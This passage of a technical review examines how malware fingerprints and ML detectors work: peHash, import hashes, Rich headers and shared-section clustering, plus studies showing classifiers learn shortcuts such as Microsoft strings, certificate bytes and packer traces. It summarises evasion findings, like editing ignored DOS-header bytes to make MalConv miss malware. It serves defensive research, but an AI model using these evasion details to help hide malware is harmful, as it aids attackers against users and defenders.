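where m is the number of files and ε is an upper estimate of how many files peHash has put in the wrong group. They suggest setting ε at about 1% of m. If a classifier reaches a recall of 80% against the peHash groups, its true recall on those files is then at most 81%. Anyone who reports a much higher figure for it from a small labelled dataset has probably used a dataset that was too easy. The inequality gives only an upper limit, because it cannot detect a classifier that splits a family along the boundaries between peHash groups.

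### Four million reports from VirusTotal

The largest study in favour of such fingerprints is *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* by Abuadbba, Lamont and colleagues (2025). They used reports on more than four million PE files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The reports fall into four groups of 1,061,151 each, three from March to June 2022 and one from March and April 2023. Following common practice, they call a file malicious if at least four products flag it.

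They first counted how many files shared a feature with another file in the same group. Between 16% and 18.5% of files had a repeated SHA-256 hash, meaning they were exact copies. For TLSH, the similarity hash that Joyce and colleagues used to filter EMBER2024, the figure was 17.9% to 20.7%. The parts inside the files repeated far more often. At least 82% of files had the same list of imported functions as another file, and 70% to 80% of sections were identical in content to another section.

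By this count, two TLSH hashes match only if they are identical. Analysts normally use TLSH to measure how different two files are, so the comparison understates what it can do. Whole-file similarity hashes do have weaknesses with programs, though. *Bytewise approximate matching* (2025) compared different versions of the same software and found their performance generally unsatisfactory. The hashes missed related files after local changes and matched unrelated files that contained the same embedded resources or were written in the same programming language.

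Abuadbba and colleagues then looked for what they call resilient fingerprints. These are sets of files that have identical import lists and share executable sections but differ in their file hashes. In the largest sets they sorted the shared sections into three kinds:

- "Malicious" sections have an entropy above 5. Abuadbba and colleagues believe that most of the harmful code is in these sections, often in obfuscated form.
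- "Standard" sections have an entropy of 5 or less and seem to hold ordinary supporting code.
- "Camouflage" sections have an entropy of 0 and a raw size below 4,096 bytes. They appear to be padding that changes the file's hash and makes it larger.

The 10,295 files of one spyware program contain between 10 and 50 sections each. Many of the sections are camouflage, and the section names look random. Sections with identical content have different virtual sizes and addresses from file to file. A peHash includes every section and its address, so it would differ between most of these files. But the program's main sections have exactly the same content in almost every file, and searching for the content of one section finds all the files.

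A worm that spreads through USB sticks shows how long such a constant can last. In the first group, 15,411 of its files share one high-entropy section and 11,692 others share a second. The second was still present, byte for byte, in 1,193 files from spring 2023, nine months after the first three groups ended. But a worm copies itself, so its sections can persist for years after its author has stopped work.

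Abuadbba and colleagues built two clustering methods from these observations. Top-Down first groups files with identical import lists, then looks for camouflage or malicious sections they share. Bottom-Up starts from the shared sections and ignores the imports, so it also connects files whose author has altered the import list slightly. The researchers set the thresholds on the first group only and used the other three to check that the methods generalised.

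| Method | Files linked in the three 2022 groups | Files linked in the 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 16.0–17.4% | 18.4% |
| TLSH | 17.9–19.8% | 20.7% |
| Top-Down | 30.5–31.9% | 41.1% |
| Bottom-Up | 53.1–56.4% | 58.9% |

Both methods link many more files than file hashes do, but it is harder to tell how many of the links are meaningful. Abuadbba and colleagues identify each section by the first two and last two characters of its content hash, and the worm's camouflage section is d47e. The MD5 hash of no data is d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e, so this section is very probably empty. An empty section would fit a file compressed with UPX, as would the worm's other two sections, which have entropies of about 7.9 and 2.8. An empty section links a file to every other program that has one, including harmless programs.

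In the first group, camouflage sections alone linked 457,365 files in 26 clusters, and 21 of those clusters contained both files that count as malicious and files that do not. Abuadbba and colleagues treat such mixed clusters as successes, so their false-positive rate of about 1% for Bottom-Up counts only clusters in which no file was flagged by four products. It does not mean that 99% of the linked files are malware.

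Both methods are meant for triage, the first sorting of incoming files that determines what analysts examine next. They are meant to supplement file hashes, not to decide whether a file is malicious. A cluster that is only partly malicious can still be useful for triage, because an analyst who has examined one member knows where to look in the others. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend Top-Down for analysts who want to understand what a group of files is for, and Bottom-Up for those who want to catch as many related files as possible.

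Neither method would recognise the payload section in the constructed example, because both compare sections by a hash of their content, and that hash changes with every key.

### The import hash

The import hash, or imphash, is an MD5 hash of the list of functions that a PE file imports from shared libraries. To compute it, software writes each import in lower case as library and function, such as kernel32.createfilea, joins the entries in the order they appear in the file, and hashes the resulting text.

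The functions a program imports give some indication of its behaviour, but their order gives almost none, because the program would run identically if they were listed differently. The order depends on how the programmer arranged the source code and how the linker combined the compiled files, so matching import hashes can connect samples to one author or toolkit, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) explains. Ten functions from one library can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders. Linkers do not choose among these at random, but two programmers who independently need the same ten functions may well end up with different lists.

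The security company Mandiant developed the import hash to track groups of attackers. Its *Tracking Malware with Import Hashing* (2014) describes a group's backdoors as one of the key ways to follow its activities over time, alongside its servers and email addresses. An investigator who finds a backdoor in one company's network can compute its import hash and search a large collection for other files that share it. If those files contact servers that the investigator already knows from another break-in, the evidence linking the two break-ins becomes much stronger.

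VirusTotal soon added the import hash to its reports. Softpedia's *VirusTotal Introduces imphash for Portable Executables* quotes VirusTotal as saying that the property "might not be very useful on its own" in a single report. It becomes useful when analysts can search for it across many files. Analysts also use it in detection rules, since YARA can test for an import hash or a raw size with a single condition. Magonia Research's *Detection Content* publishes lists of import hashes for particular malware families and attack tools for use in such rules.

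The import hash no longer matches if the malware's author adds one function or changes the order, and a packed file usually lists only the few functions that the packer needs. Tomonaga (2016), in *Classifying Malware using Import API and Fuzzy Hashing*, addresses the first problem with impfuzzy, a similarity hash of the import list that still matches when lists differ slightly. A companion tool addresses the second by computing impfuzzy for programs in memory, where a packed program has already unpacked itself.

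LloydLabs' *Introducing Exphash* (2023) applies the same idea to the functions that a library offers to other programs. Some attackers give a malicious library the name of a legitimate one and place it where a trusted program will load it by mistake. Such a library often offers only some of the original's functions, and their names can form a recognisable pattern. Exphash is the SHA-256 hash of those names in their numbered order.

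### The Rich header

The Rich header is a clearer case of a build artefact, because it has no function when the program runs. *Rich Headers* (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020) reports that Microsoft's linker has written it into every native program since an update to Visual Studio 97, and that developers cannot turn it off. Each entry in the header contains a number for a tool (such as a particular compiler), the tool's build number, and how many times the build used it. *Leveraging the PE Rich Header for Static Malware Linking and Detection* (Dubyk, 2019) notes that programs built with other linkers, such as those of the GCC tools, do not have a Rich header.

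The entries in the Rich header describe the tools used to build a program and the size of the project. If a malware author adds two source files to a project and rebuilds it on the same computer, the tools and build numbers stay the same and one of the counts rises by two. If somebody else compiles the same source code with a different version of Visual Studio, the build numbers change although the program behaves in the same way. The Rich header can therefore distinguish two operators who use the same malware, which a description of its behaviour could not do.

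*Finding the Needle* (Webster, Kolosnjaji, von Pentz et al., 2017) tested the Rich header on 964,816 malware samples, using it to find similar malware, recognise different versions of the same malware, and detect when somebody had built it in a different environment, which might point to a different group. A search took less than 6.73 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, fast enough to compare each new file with the whole collection as it arrives. YARA can read the header, so an analyst can write a rule for a particular combination of build tools. However, an attacker can forge the header, so a match on its own is weak support for naming a group.

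### Regularities that no expert would name

The history of the Rich header also supports the most general argument for letting a classifier use such values. Microsoft never announced or documented the header. Kálnai and Poslušný's conference slides, also titled *Rich Headers* (2019), date its introduction to 1997, an early article about it to 2004, and the study by Webster and colleagues to 2017. For several years, an expert listing meaningful features would probably have left it out. A learning algorithm given the raw headers could have used the differences from the start, without anyone knowing what they meant. Experts can judge only the regularities they know about, so a rule that discards every unexplained feature will also discard useful ones.

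It is less clear how well learners can find such regularities without human help. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues trained two classifiers on 2,964 malware files from 323 families, about nine files per family. In cross-validation, boosted trees that used the EMBER features chose the right family for 72.4% of files, compared with 48.7% for a neural network that read the raw bytes. With so few examples, the classifier did much better when people had already decided what to measure. Experts may still not know which of the 2,381 EMBER numbers will matter or which exact values to look for, but the trees can learn both from the data. The result does not show how much of the trees' accuracy came from build artefacts.

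### What the view has to assume

A build artefact can serve as evidence only if attackers keep their builds or tools for at least as long as the investigation lasts and nobody has copied the trace on purpose. The value must also be rare among unrelated files, which is difficult to judge from a malware collection. Hexacorn's *PE Section names* describes a list of unusual section names, kept for years and drawn from a large set of malicious files and a small set of well-known clean ones. Hexacorn thought the list covered most of what one would meet in practice, but after downloading clean software in bulk for about five years, concluded that it had missed a great deal and called the mistake "a classic availability error". A section name that looks like one malware author's signature may belong to a legitimate program that the analyst has never seen.

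Forensic scientists express the strength of a trace as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the trace if the sample comes from the suspected source, divided by the probability if it does not. For the raw size in the constructed example, the ratio is

0.95 / (2 / 9,000) ≈ 4,275

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the evidence gives the odds after it. Each further trace multiplies the odds again, which is why a second condition improved the size rule's precision so much. Analysts collect many traces because several weak ones can together make a strong case.

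Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the traces are independent, so that an unrelated file with one of them is no more likely than any other unrelated file to have the next. Traces from the same build often aren't independent. For instance, a matching raw size adds nothing to a matching peHash, because the size is already one of its inputs. The import hash seems a better second trace, but if a packer determines both the import list and the section layout, the files it produces will tend to match on both.

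## The case for calling them shortcuts

Researchers who call build artefacts shortcuts are mostly thinking of detection. Buyers expect a detector to recognise malware among files built after training ended, and such files are the norm. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to one machine.

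According to Arp and colleagues, a model that learns a spurious correlation "adapts to these artifacts instead of solving the actual task". Its accuracy is then a poor guide to how well it will classify files built differently. A random split of the data hides the problem, so researchers have made their case mainly by looking inside accurate classifiers to see what made them accurate.

### Detectors that recognised Microsoft's files

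Anyone training a malware detector also needs harmless files, which are harder to collect than malware. Volunteers run public malware collections, and a computer left open to attack gathers samples by itself. Harmless programs do not spread by themselves, so most researchers took theirs from an installation of Windows.

*An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016) examined what a classifier learns from such data. A byte n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes. The classifier was told which of 200,000 common six-byte runs each file contained. It gave every run a weight and added up the weights of the runs in the file. A penalty during training pushed most weights to zero.

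They trained one model on 175,875 malicious files from the public collection Virus Share and 269,431 benign files. All but 1,195 of the benign files came from Windows. They trained another on 200,000 malicious and 200,000 benign files from an antivirus company, none of which were Microsoft programs. In the table, both classes count equally towards accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. Open Malware is a separate collection with no benign files, so its row gives the share of malware detected.

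| Test files | Model trained on Windows files | Model trained on the company's files |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 8 files and Virus Share malware | 99.6% | 87.0% |
| The company's files, malicious and benign | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| Open Malware | 97.2% | 81.2% |

The Windows-trained model was almost perfect on Windows 8 files, although its training data contained only other versions of Windows. On the company's files it was not far above chance. Raff and colleagues concluded that it had learned the task "is it a windows executable?" instead of "is it malware?". It classed files as malicious unless they showed signs of coming from Microsoft. This rule works well on Open Malware, since none of those files came from Microsoft, but it also flags much of the harmless software from other developers. The training data included a few benign files from a freeware site and from the programming tools Cygwin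 and MinGW. The model flagged 43% of the freeware and 39% of the tools as malware, even though it had been trained on these files.

The features it selected fit this explanation. Windows programs usually contain the words "Microsoft Corporation", stored with two bytes per letter, so a run of six bytes covers three letters. The fragments "Cor", "orp" and "rpo" were among the runs that remained under the strongest penalty. Models that used only about ten runs reached 91% accuracy in cross-validation. Critics had suspected the Adobe classifier of the same mistake.

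Raff and Nicholas later found that almost all the papers in their survey had used benign files from Windows. The main exceptions came from companies with private collections. Many accuracies published before 2020 are therefore probably too high, and nobody can work out by how much without the original files.

The result is stronger evidence of a problem with the data than with the features. The model trained on the company's files also learned partly from text, such as the names of imported libraries and functions, yet it did far better on files from elsewhere. Byte n-grams are still in use, and Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, call them the only approach they have found that is small and fast enough for many real deployments. Training on much more data improved the n-gram models' detection of new malware by up to 30% on a standard measure.

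### When the source of a file predicts its label

Sampling at random from a large public collection can cause the same confusion. AndroZoo holds more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, and about 80% of them come from Google's store. Arp and colleagues found that about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese app markets. Harmless and malicious apps sampled from AndroZoo will therefore differ in origin as groups.

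One experiment measured how the source of malicious apps affects their detection. It first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google's store. The share of malware detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for the detector DREBIN and from 88.3% to 73.4% for another detector, OPSEQS. DREBIN's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten in eleven apps were harmless. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

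Arp and colleagues also studied programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code, a task much closer to campaign identification. As is usual for this task, the test data came from a programming contest, with 1,632 files by 204 people who each solved the same eight problems. Many contestants paste a personal template into every solution, whether or not they need it. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After they retrained the methods without that code, the two were only 6% and 7% below their original accuracy.

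A personal template is good evidence of authorship, so by forensic analysts' reasoning the programs were not wrong to use it. Arp and colleagues object that the contest encourages people to reuse templates, which are less common in ordinary code. A trace can therefore be a shortcut even when the aim is to identify the author, if the way the data was collected made the trace more common than it will be in real cases. The retrained methods did nearly as well with other traits, which were more reliable and had been available from the start, though the templates were easier to learn.

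Arp and colleagues describe a close parallel to the payload size in their work on software vulnerabilities. In a standard set of 39,757 code fragments, about a quarter have a vulnerability. Some sizes of buffer, a block of memory that a program reserves for data, occur almost only in safe fragments. A 32-byte buffer occurs 116 times, 115 of them in safe fragments, and a 1,024-byte buffer occurs 100 times, 96 of them in safe fragments. They conclude that VulDeePecker, a neural network trained on the set, relied on combinations of such artefacts.

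They do not show that the network used exact sizes, and it probably could not have, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders. Their comparison with a simpler model is better evidence. At the same rate of false alarms, a linear classifier that used only sequences of three tokens found 96.3% of the vulnerable fragments, while the network found 81.8%. The network's ability to follow the order of a whole program brought no advantage on this data.

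Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) go further in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* and ask whether the input contains the answer at all. Researchers in vulnerability detection usually give a classifier a single function and ask whether it has a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme found that, for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, nobody could decide this without knowing how the rest of the program calls the function. Yet a simple classifier given only word counts scored about as well as the best published methods. If the input is not enough to tell whether a function is flawed, a high score must come from something other than recognising the flaw.

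Packed malware raises a similar problem. A static classifier cannot analyze the instructions in an encrypted payload, so when it labels such a file correctly, it must be using the wrapping or something else outside the payload. Whether the wrapping is legitimate evidence is a separate dispute.

### Where networks that read raw bytes look

Some detectors have no list of features chosen by people. MalConv, which Raff and others designed, is a neural network that takes in the raw bytes of a file and returns the probability that it is malicious. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, asked which bytes had the most influence on it. They used integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input i of a file x the contribution

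IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where f is the network's output and x′ is a neutral starting point. The method moves in small steps from the starting point to the file and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. The contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for the file and the output for the starting point. Demetrio and colleagues started from an empty file. They rejected a file full of zeros because the network already gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

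Bytes in the DOS header influenced MalConv's classification, although modern Windows uses only two of the header's fields. The COFF and optional headers contributed more than any section. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned little of use from the code and data, but their chart also shows a large influence from the .text section.

They then altered only bytes in the DOS header that Windows ignores, so the programs behaved as before. MalConv no longer recognised 52 of 60 malicious files as malware. This shows that meaningless bytes can outweigh everything else in a file. It is weaker evidence that headers normally decide the outcome, because other researchers had already fooled MalConv by appending bytes to files.

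Perasso and colleagues tried to measure this reliance in two networks trained on the files in EMBER. One was MalConv, which in their version reads the first megabyte of a file, and the other was BBDNN, a deeper network that reads the first 100 KB. They tested both on 210 malicious programs, 30 each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign programs from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation.

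For each file they computed integrated gradients, again starting from an empty file. They squared the contributions, summed them within each region, and divided by the file's total. The table gives the average shares. "Code" is the .text section, or the first executable section if the malware's author had renamed or removed .text. "Slack" is the empty space that compilers leave at the end of a section.

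| Region | MalConv, benign | MalConv, malicious | BBDNN, benign | BBDNN, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 53.9% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| Slack | 25.7% | 9.1% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| DOS header | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Overlay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Code had the largest share in every column, but slack's share was remarkable for so little space. With the default alignment of 512 bytes, a section has at most 511 bytes of slack, yet this empty space accounted for a quarter of MalConv's attribution and two-fifths of BBDNN's in the benign files.

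Perasso and colleagues score each network by subtracting the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay from the share of the code. A score of zero or less would mean that the network gave these meaningless regions at least as much weight as the code. They report 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN and regard the two networks as similar, although the averages in their table give about 0.23 for BBDNN.

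Some of these results depend on the choice of files and regions. Slack has a much larger share of the attribution in the benign files than in the malicious ones, but the benign files all come from Microsoft, so the difference may reflect how Microsoft builds Windows. The score also excludes the COFF and optional headers, where Demetrio and colleagues found the strongest influence. Between 9% and 33% of the attribution fell outside the four regions in the table, and some of it may belong to those headers.

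The zeros for the overlay have no clear explanation. A network that reads only the beginning of a file may never reach the overlay. Perasso and colleagues count 283 files that are too long for BBDNN, but only 100 that are too long for MalConv. In the other 320 files, either the overlay was missing or MalConv gave it no weight.

### Six mixtures of packed and unpacked files

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, studied how the mix of training data determines what a classifier learns. They used the "wild" dataset of 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed benign files and 4,396 unpacked benign files. It describes each file by 56,526 features, including header fields, imported functions, strings, byte n-grams and short sequences of processor instructions. From these files they drew six training mixtures of 8,792 files each. Half of each mixture was packed malware, and the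 packed share of the benign half rose from 0% to 100% across the six.

| Mixture | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | The string QQSV, entropy |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, fragments of text |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, fragments of text |
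| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, fragments of text |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes, fragments of text |

Mohammed and Zhang trained TabNet, a neural network for tables of numbers, five times on each mixture and required at least 90% accuracy in every run. The rules inside such a network are hard for people to read, so they applied TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate another classifier. The tree learns from the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, and each feature gets an importance score based on how much it contributes to the tree's decisions.

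In the last step, Mohammed and Zhang examined each leading feature by hand with the help of security experts. They searched the files for it, read the bytes around it, noted the section it appeared in and counted how many files of each kind contained it. They then labelled the feature as related to behaviour or as an artefact.

In the first mixture, the string QQSV was the most important feature in four of the five runs, with scores between 0.43 and 0.53. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files, but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. QQSV is not a word. A tool that extracts strings collects any run of printable characters, and these four letters happen to be the byte values 51, 51, 53 and 56 in hexadecimal. On a 32-bit Intel processor, those bytes are the instructions

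push ecx; push ecx; push ebx; push esi

which put the contents of processor registers on the stack, the program's working memory. Compilers often place instructions like these at the start of a function, to reserve space and to save values that the function is about to overwrite. Mohammed and Zhang found the sequence in the .text sections of unpacked files, which also consistently had a Rich header, and concluded that it came from Microsoft's compiler. In packed malware the packer has compressed or encrypted the code, so the four bytes rarely appear together. The classifier was using QQSV as a sign that a file's code was readable, and in this mixture every such file was harmless.

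QQSV became less useful once some benign files were packed too. In the second mixture, where the benign half included 879 packed files, the most predictive features were runs of bytes from digital certificates. A publisher can sign a program, and the signature and certificates usually sit after the last section. Certificates encode their fields as short numeric codes, and several of the top byte runs can be read directly. The run 01 05 05 07 03 08 ends the code for a certificate that vouches for the time of signing. Another run contains the country field, followed by its length and the letters "US".

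These bytes remained the top features in the rest of the mixtures. In one run on the third mixture, the time-stamping code appeared in 1,615 unpacked and 1,174 packed benign files, but in only 180 malicious ones. The secondary features were mostly fragments of text stored with two bytes per letter, such as parts of function names and version information. Even in the sixth mixture, where every file was packed, the classifier could separate the classes by whether a file had a certificate.

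Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiment with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and again found that certificate bytes ranked highest in most runs. In one run on the second mixture, the most important feature was the text "oratio". It probably comes from "Corporation" and, if so, is similar to the fragments that Raff and colleagues found ten years earlier.

From all this they estimate that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

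### How far the study can be trusted

No mixture contained unpacked malware, so the study cannot show how a classifier would label a malicious program with readable code. If a classifier trained on the first mixture labelled such a program harmless because of QQSV, that would be direct evidence of a shortcut with serious consequences. Mohammed and Zhang fault the classifier for relying on artefacts instead of malicious behaviour, but packing hid most of the malware's code, so the data contained little behaviour to learn from. Their sixth mixture is the fairest test because whether a program was packed could no longer separate the classes.

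No published count supports the estimate of 85–90%. Mohammed and Zhang list the three leading features of every run for the first, third and fifth mixtures, which makes 45 entries. Of these, 13 (29%) are instruction sequences, which they treat as signals of behaviour. Instruction sequences account for about 19% of the listed features' total importance score. Four more entries are imported functions, which at least bear on what a program can do. The remaining mixtures might bring the average down, but the listed features do not support a figure as low as 10–15% for behaviour.

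The line between behaviour and artefact is also unclear. Mohammed and Zhang count QQSV, a sequence of four push instructions, as a compiler artefact and the sequence push, jmp, push, push as behaviour, though neither sequence shows whether a program steals passwords.

The weakest part of their case is the evidence that the pattern extends to other data. They trained XGBoost on EMBER and ran TRUSTEE three times. In one run, a number describing byte entropy received an importance of 1.0. In another, the import of GetDC, a function used for drawing on the screen, received 1.0. In the third, the number of web addresses in the file received 0.77 and one byte's frequency 0.23. They infer that the classifier depends almost entirely on one feature at a time. But it is hard to believe that a classifier with 500 trees and an accuracy above 95% separated malware from harmless files by checking for one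 drawing function.

An importance of 1.0 means that the surrogate tree itself used only one feature. A small tree can assign all the importance to one of several related features, and a different sample can shift it to another. The top feature differed in each of the three runs, which suggests an unstable surrogate more than a classifier that relies on a single feature. Mohammed and Zhang do not report how often their trees agreed with the classifiers they approximated, so readers cannot tell how much of each classifier the tree captured. The general limits of such explanations apply to the other experiments too, but there the same kinds of features recurred across runs.

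Two smaller problems affect the comparisons. The first mixture's row in the XGBoost table repeats TabNet's features and scores to the third decimal place. This looks like a copying error, so the agreement between the two learners on QQSV is unconfirmed. The five runs on the first mixture were also less independent than the design suggests, because the mixture needs all 4,396 unpacked benign files in the dataset and only the malware could change from run to run.

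Whether certificate bytes are a shortcut is also debatable. A publisher who signs a program must usually prove an identity to the company that issues the certificate, which is inconvenient for criminals. In the third mixture, 63% of benign files and 4% of malicious files contained the time-stamping code, so benign files were about 15 times as likely to contain it.

Its absence was much weaker evidence. A file without the code was only about 2.6 times as likely to be malicious, and a rule that flagged every such file would raise a false alarm on more than a third of benign files. These ratios hold only for this collection, and small developers often do not sign their programs. The feature records only whether the bytes are present, so it cannot distinguish a valid signature from a broken or copied one, as Windows can. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence when software verifies the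 signature, but matching bytes is a poor substitute for that check.

The main observation survives these objections. Decoding the four bytes of QQSV confirms that it is a compiler pattern, and the counts explain why it separated the files in the first mixture. When Mohammed and Zhang changed only the benign half of the data, the leading feature changed from one that indicates readable code to one that indicates a signed file. Neither feature describes malware behaviour. Both are marks of the harmless files, so the classifiers resemble the Windows-trained model, which treated a file as malicious when the familiar marks were missing. Such a detector is most likely to fail by raising false alarms on harmless software from unfamiliar sources. A detector that learns a campaign's payload size instead errs by missing the campaign's next build.

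### Behaviour as the alternative

Mohammed and Zhang recommend adding features recorded while a program runs. Malware has to unpack itself to do any harm, so these features can capture actions that a static classifier cannot detect. *Trident* (2026) notes that attackers can manipulate static features more easily than runtime ones, but that running every file takes time and requires a carefully isolated test system, known as a sandbox.

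Records of behaviour can also inherit the bias in the files. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) ran 6,835 malicious programs from a single collection and 1,212 benign programs from four other sources. It discarded every program whose record contained fewer than two different system functions, because those programs had evaded the sandbox or stopped too early. That left 1,793 malicious programs, about a quarter of the original number, and 723 benign ones. The paper acknowledges that the differences it measured may partly reflect where the files came from. A classifier trained on the remaining records could learn which kinds of program each source supplies, and it would learn nothing from the discarded malware.

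## Does the value mark the malware or the tool that built it?

Both sides accept that classifiers pick up traces of how files were built, but they disagree first over whether those traces identify the operator or the packer. In the constructed example, the raw size of 183,296 bytes follows from the length of one operator's payload, so another customer of the same packer would almost certainly get a different number. Many packers also add a section for the code that restores the payload, and that section can be the same size in every customer's files. Searching for the payload section's size therefore finds one operator's files, while searching for the size of the restoring code finds files from everyone who used the packer. Both sizes may predict the label equally well in a training set drawn from one campaign and some unrelated files.

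### The same programs in nine packers

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) report in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that many experts at the time suspected static classifiers did well on packed malware only because they detected the packing. That would be a serious fault, because many harmless files are packed too. Among the files that one antivirus company received from customers over three years, about 75% of the malicious ones and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed.

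To separate the effect of the packer from that of the program, the researchers needed the same programs in different packers. They started with the 50,724 files of the "wild" dataset, which Mohammed and Zhang later reused. The researchers had checked the files' behaviour and packing largely by running them. They then packed every file separately with nine packers that anyone can buy or download and with a simple one of their own. Some packers failed on some files, so the resulting "lab" dataset has 341,444 packed files. For each file they computed 56,543 static features, including the size and entropy of every section. Most of their results come from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

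They first trained on unpacked harmless files and packed malware, 3,956 of each. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless files, but 23.40% of packed ones. In a harsher test, they trained on harmless files from four packers and malware from the other five, then tested with the packers swapped. Across all the ways of dividing the nine packers, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the classifier had sorted the files almost entirely by packer. Packers are also easy to learn. A classifier trained to name them reached 99.99% precision and recall.

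When harmless and malicious files share a packer, a classifier cannot tell them apart by identifying the packer. Classifiers trained and tested on a single packer still wrongly flagged only 3.5% to 9.9% of harmless files and missed only 2.7% to 8.9% of malware, depending on the packer. Classifiers using only section features were 91% to 97% accurate. Packers therefore preserve some information about the program inside, though not necessarily about what it does.

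The declared size of the initialised data was the most useful header field for every packer except UPX, but how it differed between malicious and harmless files depended on the packer. Malicious files had more initialised data than harmless ones under Themida, PECompact and three other packers, and less under Petite, MPRESS and PELock. A classifier trained on files packed with Themida could learn that more initialised data suggests malware, which would be wrong for files packed with Petite.

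The researchers' own packer encrypts the whole program with AES and appends the result as an overlay, so the rest of the file is identical for every program. A classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy on these files, mainly from file size and entropy, because the harmless programs in the collection were larger. When the researchers removed those two features and reselected the byte-sequence and string features from these files, accuracy fell to 50%. As in the constructed example, encryption preserved the size, but here the size reflected only which programs the researchers had collected.

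### Packers missing from the training data

A detector in use will encounter packers that were not in its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on files from eight of the nine packers, tested it on files from the ninth, and repeated this with each packer held out in turn.

| Packer left out of training | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.2% | 4.5% |
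| MPRESS | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Themida | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| PELock | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| UPX | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Obsidium | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| tElock | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| PECompact | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |

The classifier coped with most of the unfamiliar packers because, as in Mohammed and Zhang's study, it had learned marks of harmless files. Its most important features were header bytes from CAB files (a Microsoft archive format) stored in a program's resources. In the wild dataset, 39% of harmless files had these bytes and only 4% of malicious ones did. Most packers leave resource headers readable, so the bytes still indicated a harmless file. They failed for tElock and PECompact because those packers had successfully packed few harmless programs containing CAB files. When kkrunchy was left out, the classifier relied on version information in the resources, which kkrunchy strips.

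A more realistic test gave the opposite error. A classifier trained on the lab dataset missed about 42% of the packed malware in the wild dataset and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless files. The nine off-the-shelf packers in the lab dataset evidently did not cover the variety that criminals use.

Rietveldt (2026), in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in classifiers that treat a file's bytes as image pixels. Networks trained on files from one packer also worked on files from other packers that preserve a file's structure, but failed when packing changed the whole layout. This is modest support, since the work is a bachelor's thesis on synthetic samples.

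Commercial detectors did no better. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent VirusTotal 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each of the ten packers, and looked at six products whose vendors say they use machine learning on static features. The products flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For all 60 combinations of product and packer, the share of malware flagged was within two percentage points of the share of harmless files flagged, so a detection was almost no evidence that one of these files was malicious. VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and the products have had years to change. The result still matters for older research, because many datasets take their labels from VirusTotal. When the researchers packed 613 Windows system programs with Themida, 564 of them were each flagged by more than ten products. Under Abuadbba and colleagues'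 threshold of four detections, at least 92% of these harmless programs would count as malware.

### Families with more packing were no harder to classify

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, collected 67,000 malware samples that arrived at VirusTotal between August 2021 and March 2022, with 100 from each of 670 families. For harmless files, they installed the packages in Chocolatey, a catalogue of Windows software, and kept 16,611 programs from more than 1,400 signers, so their classifier could not succeed just by recognising Microsoft software. They computed largely the same static features as Aghakhani and colleagues and trained random forests for detection and family classification.

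If packing hid what a classifier needs, accuracy should be lower for families with many packed samples. Dambra and colleagues correlated each family's share of packed samples with accuracy on that family. A correlation coefficient of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The coefficient was 0.015 for detection and 0.0001 for family classification. With 670 families, chance alone often produces values up to about 0.08 in either direction, so the results are consistent with no linear relationship and rule out a strong one.

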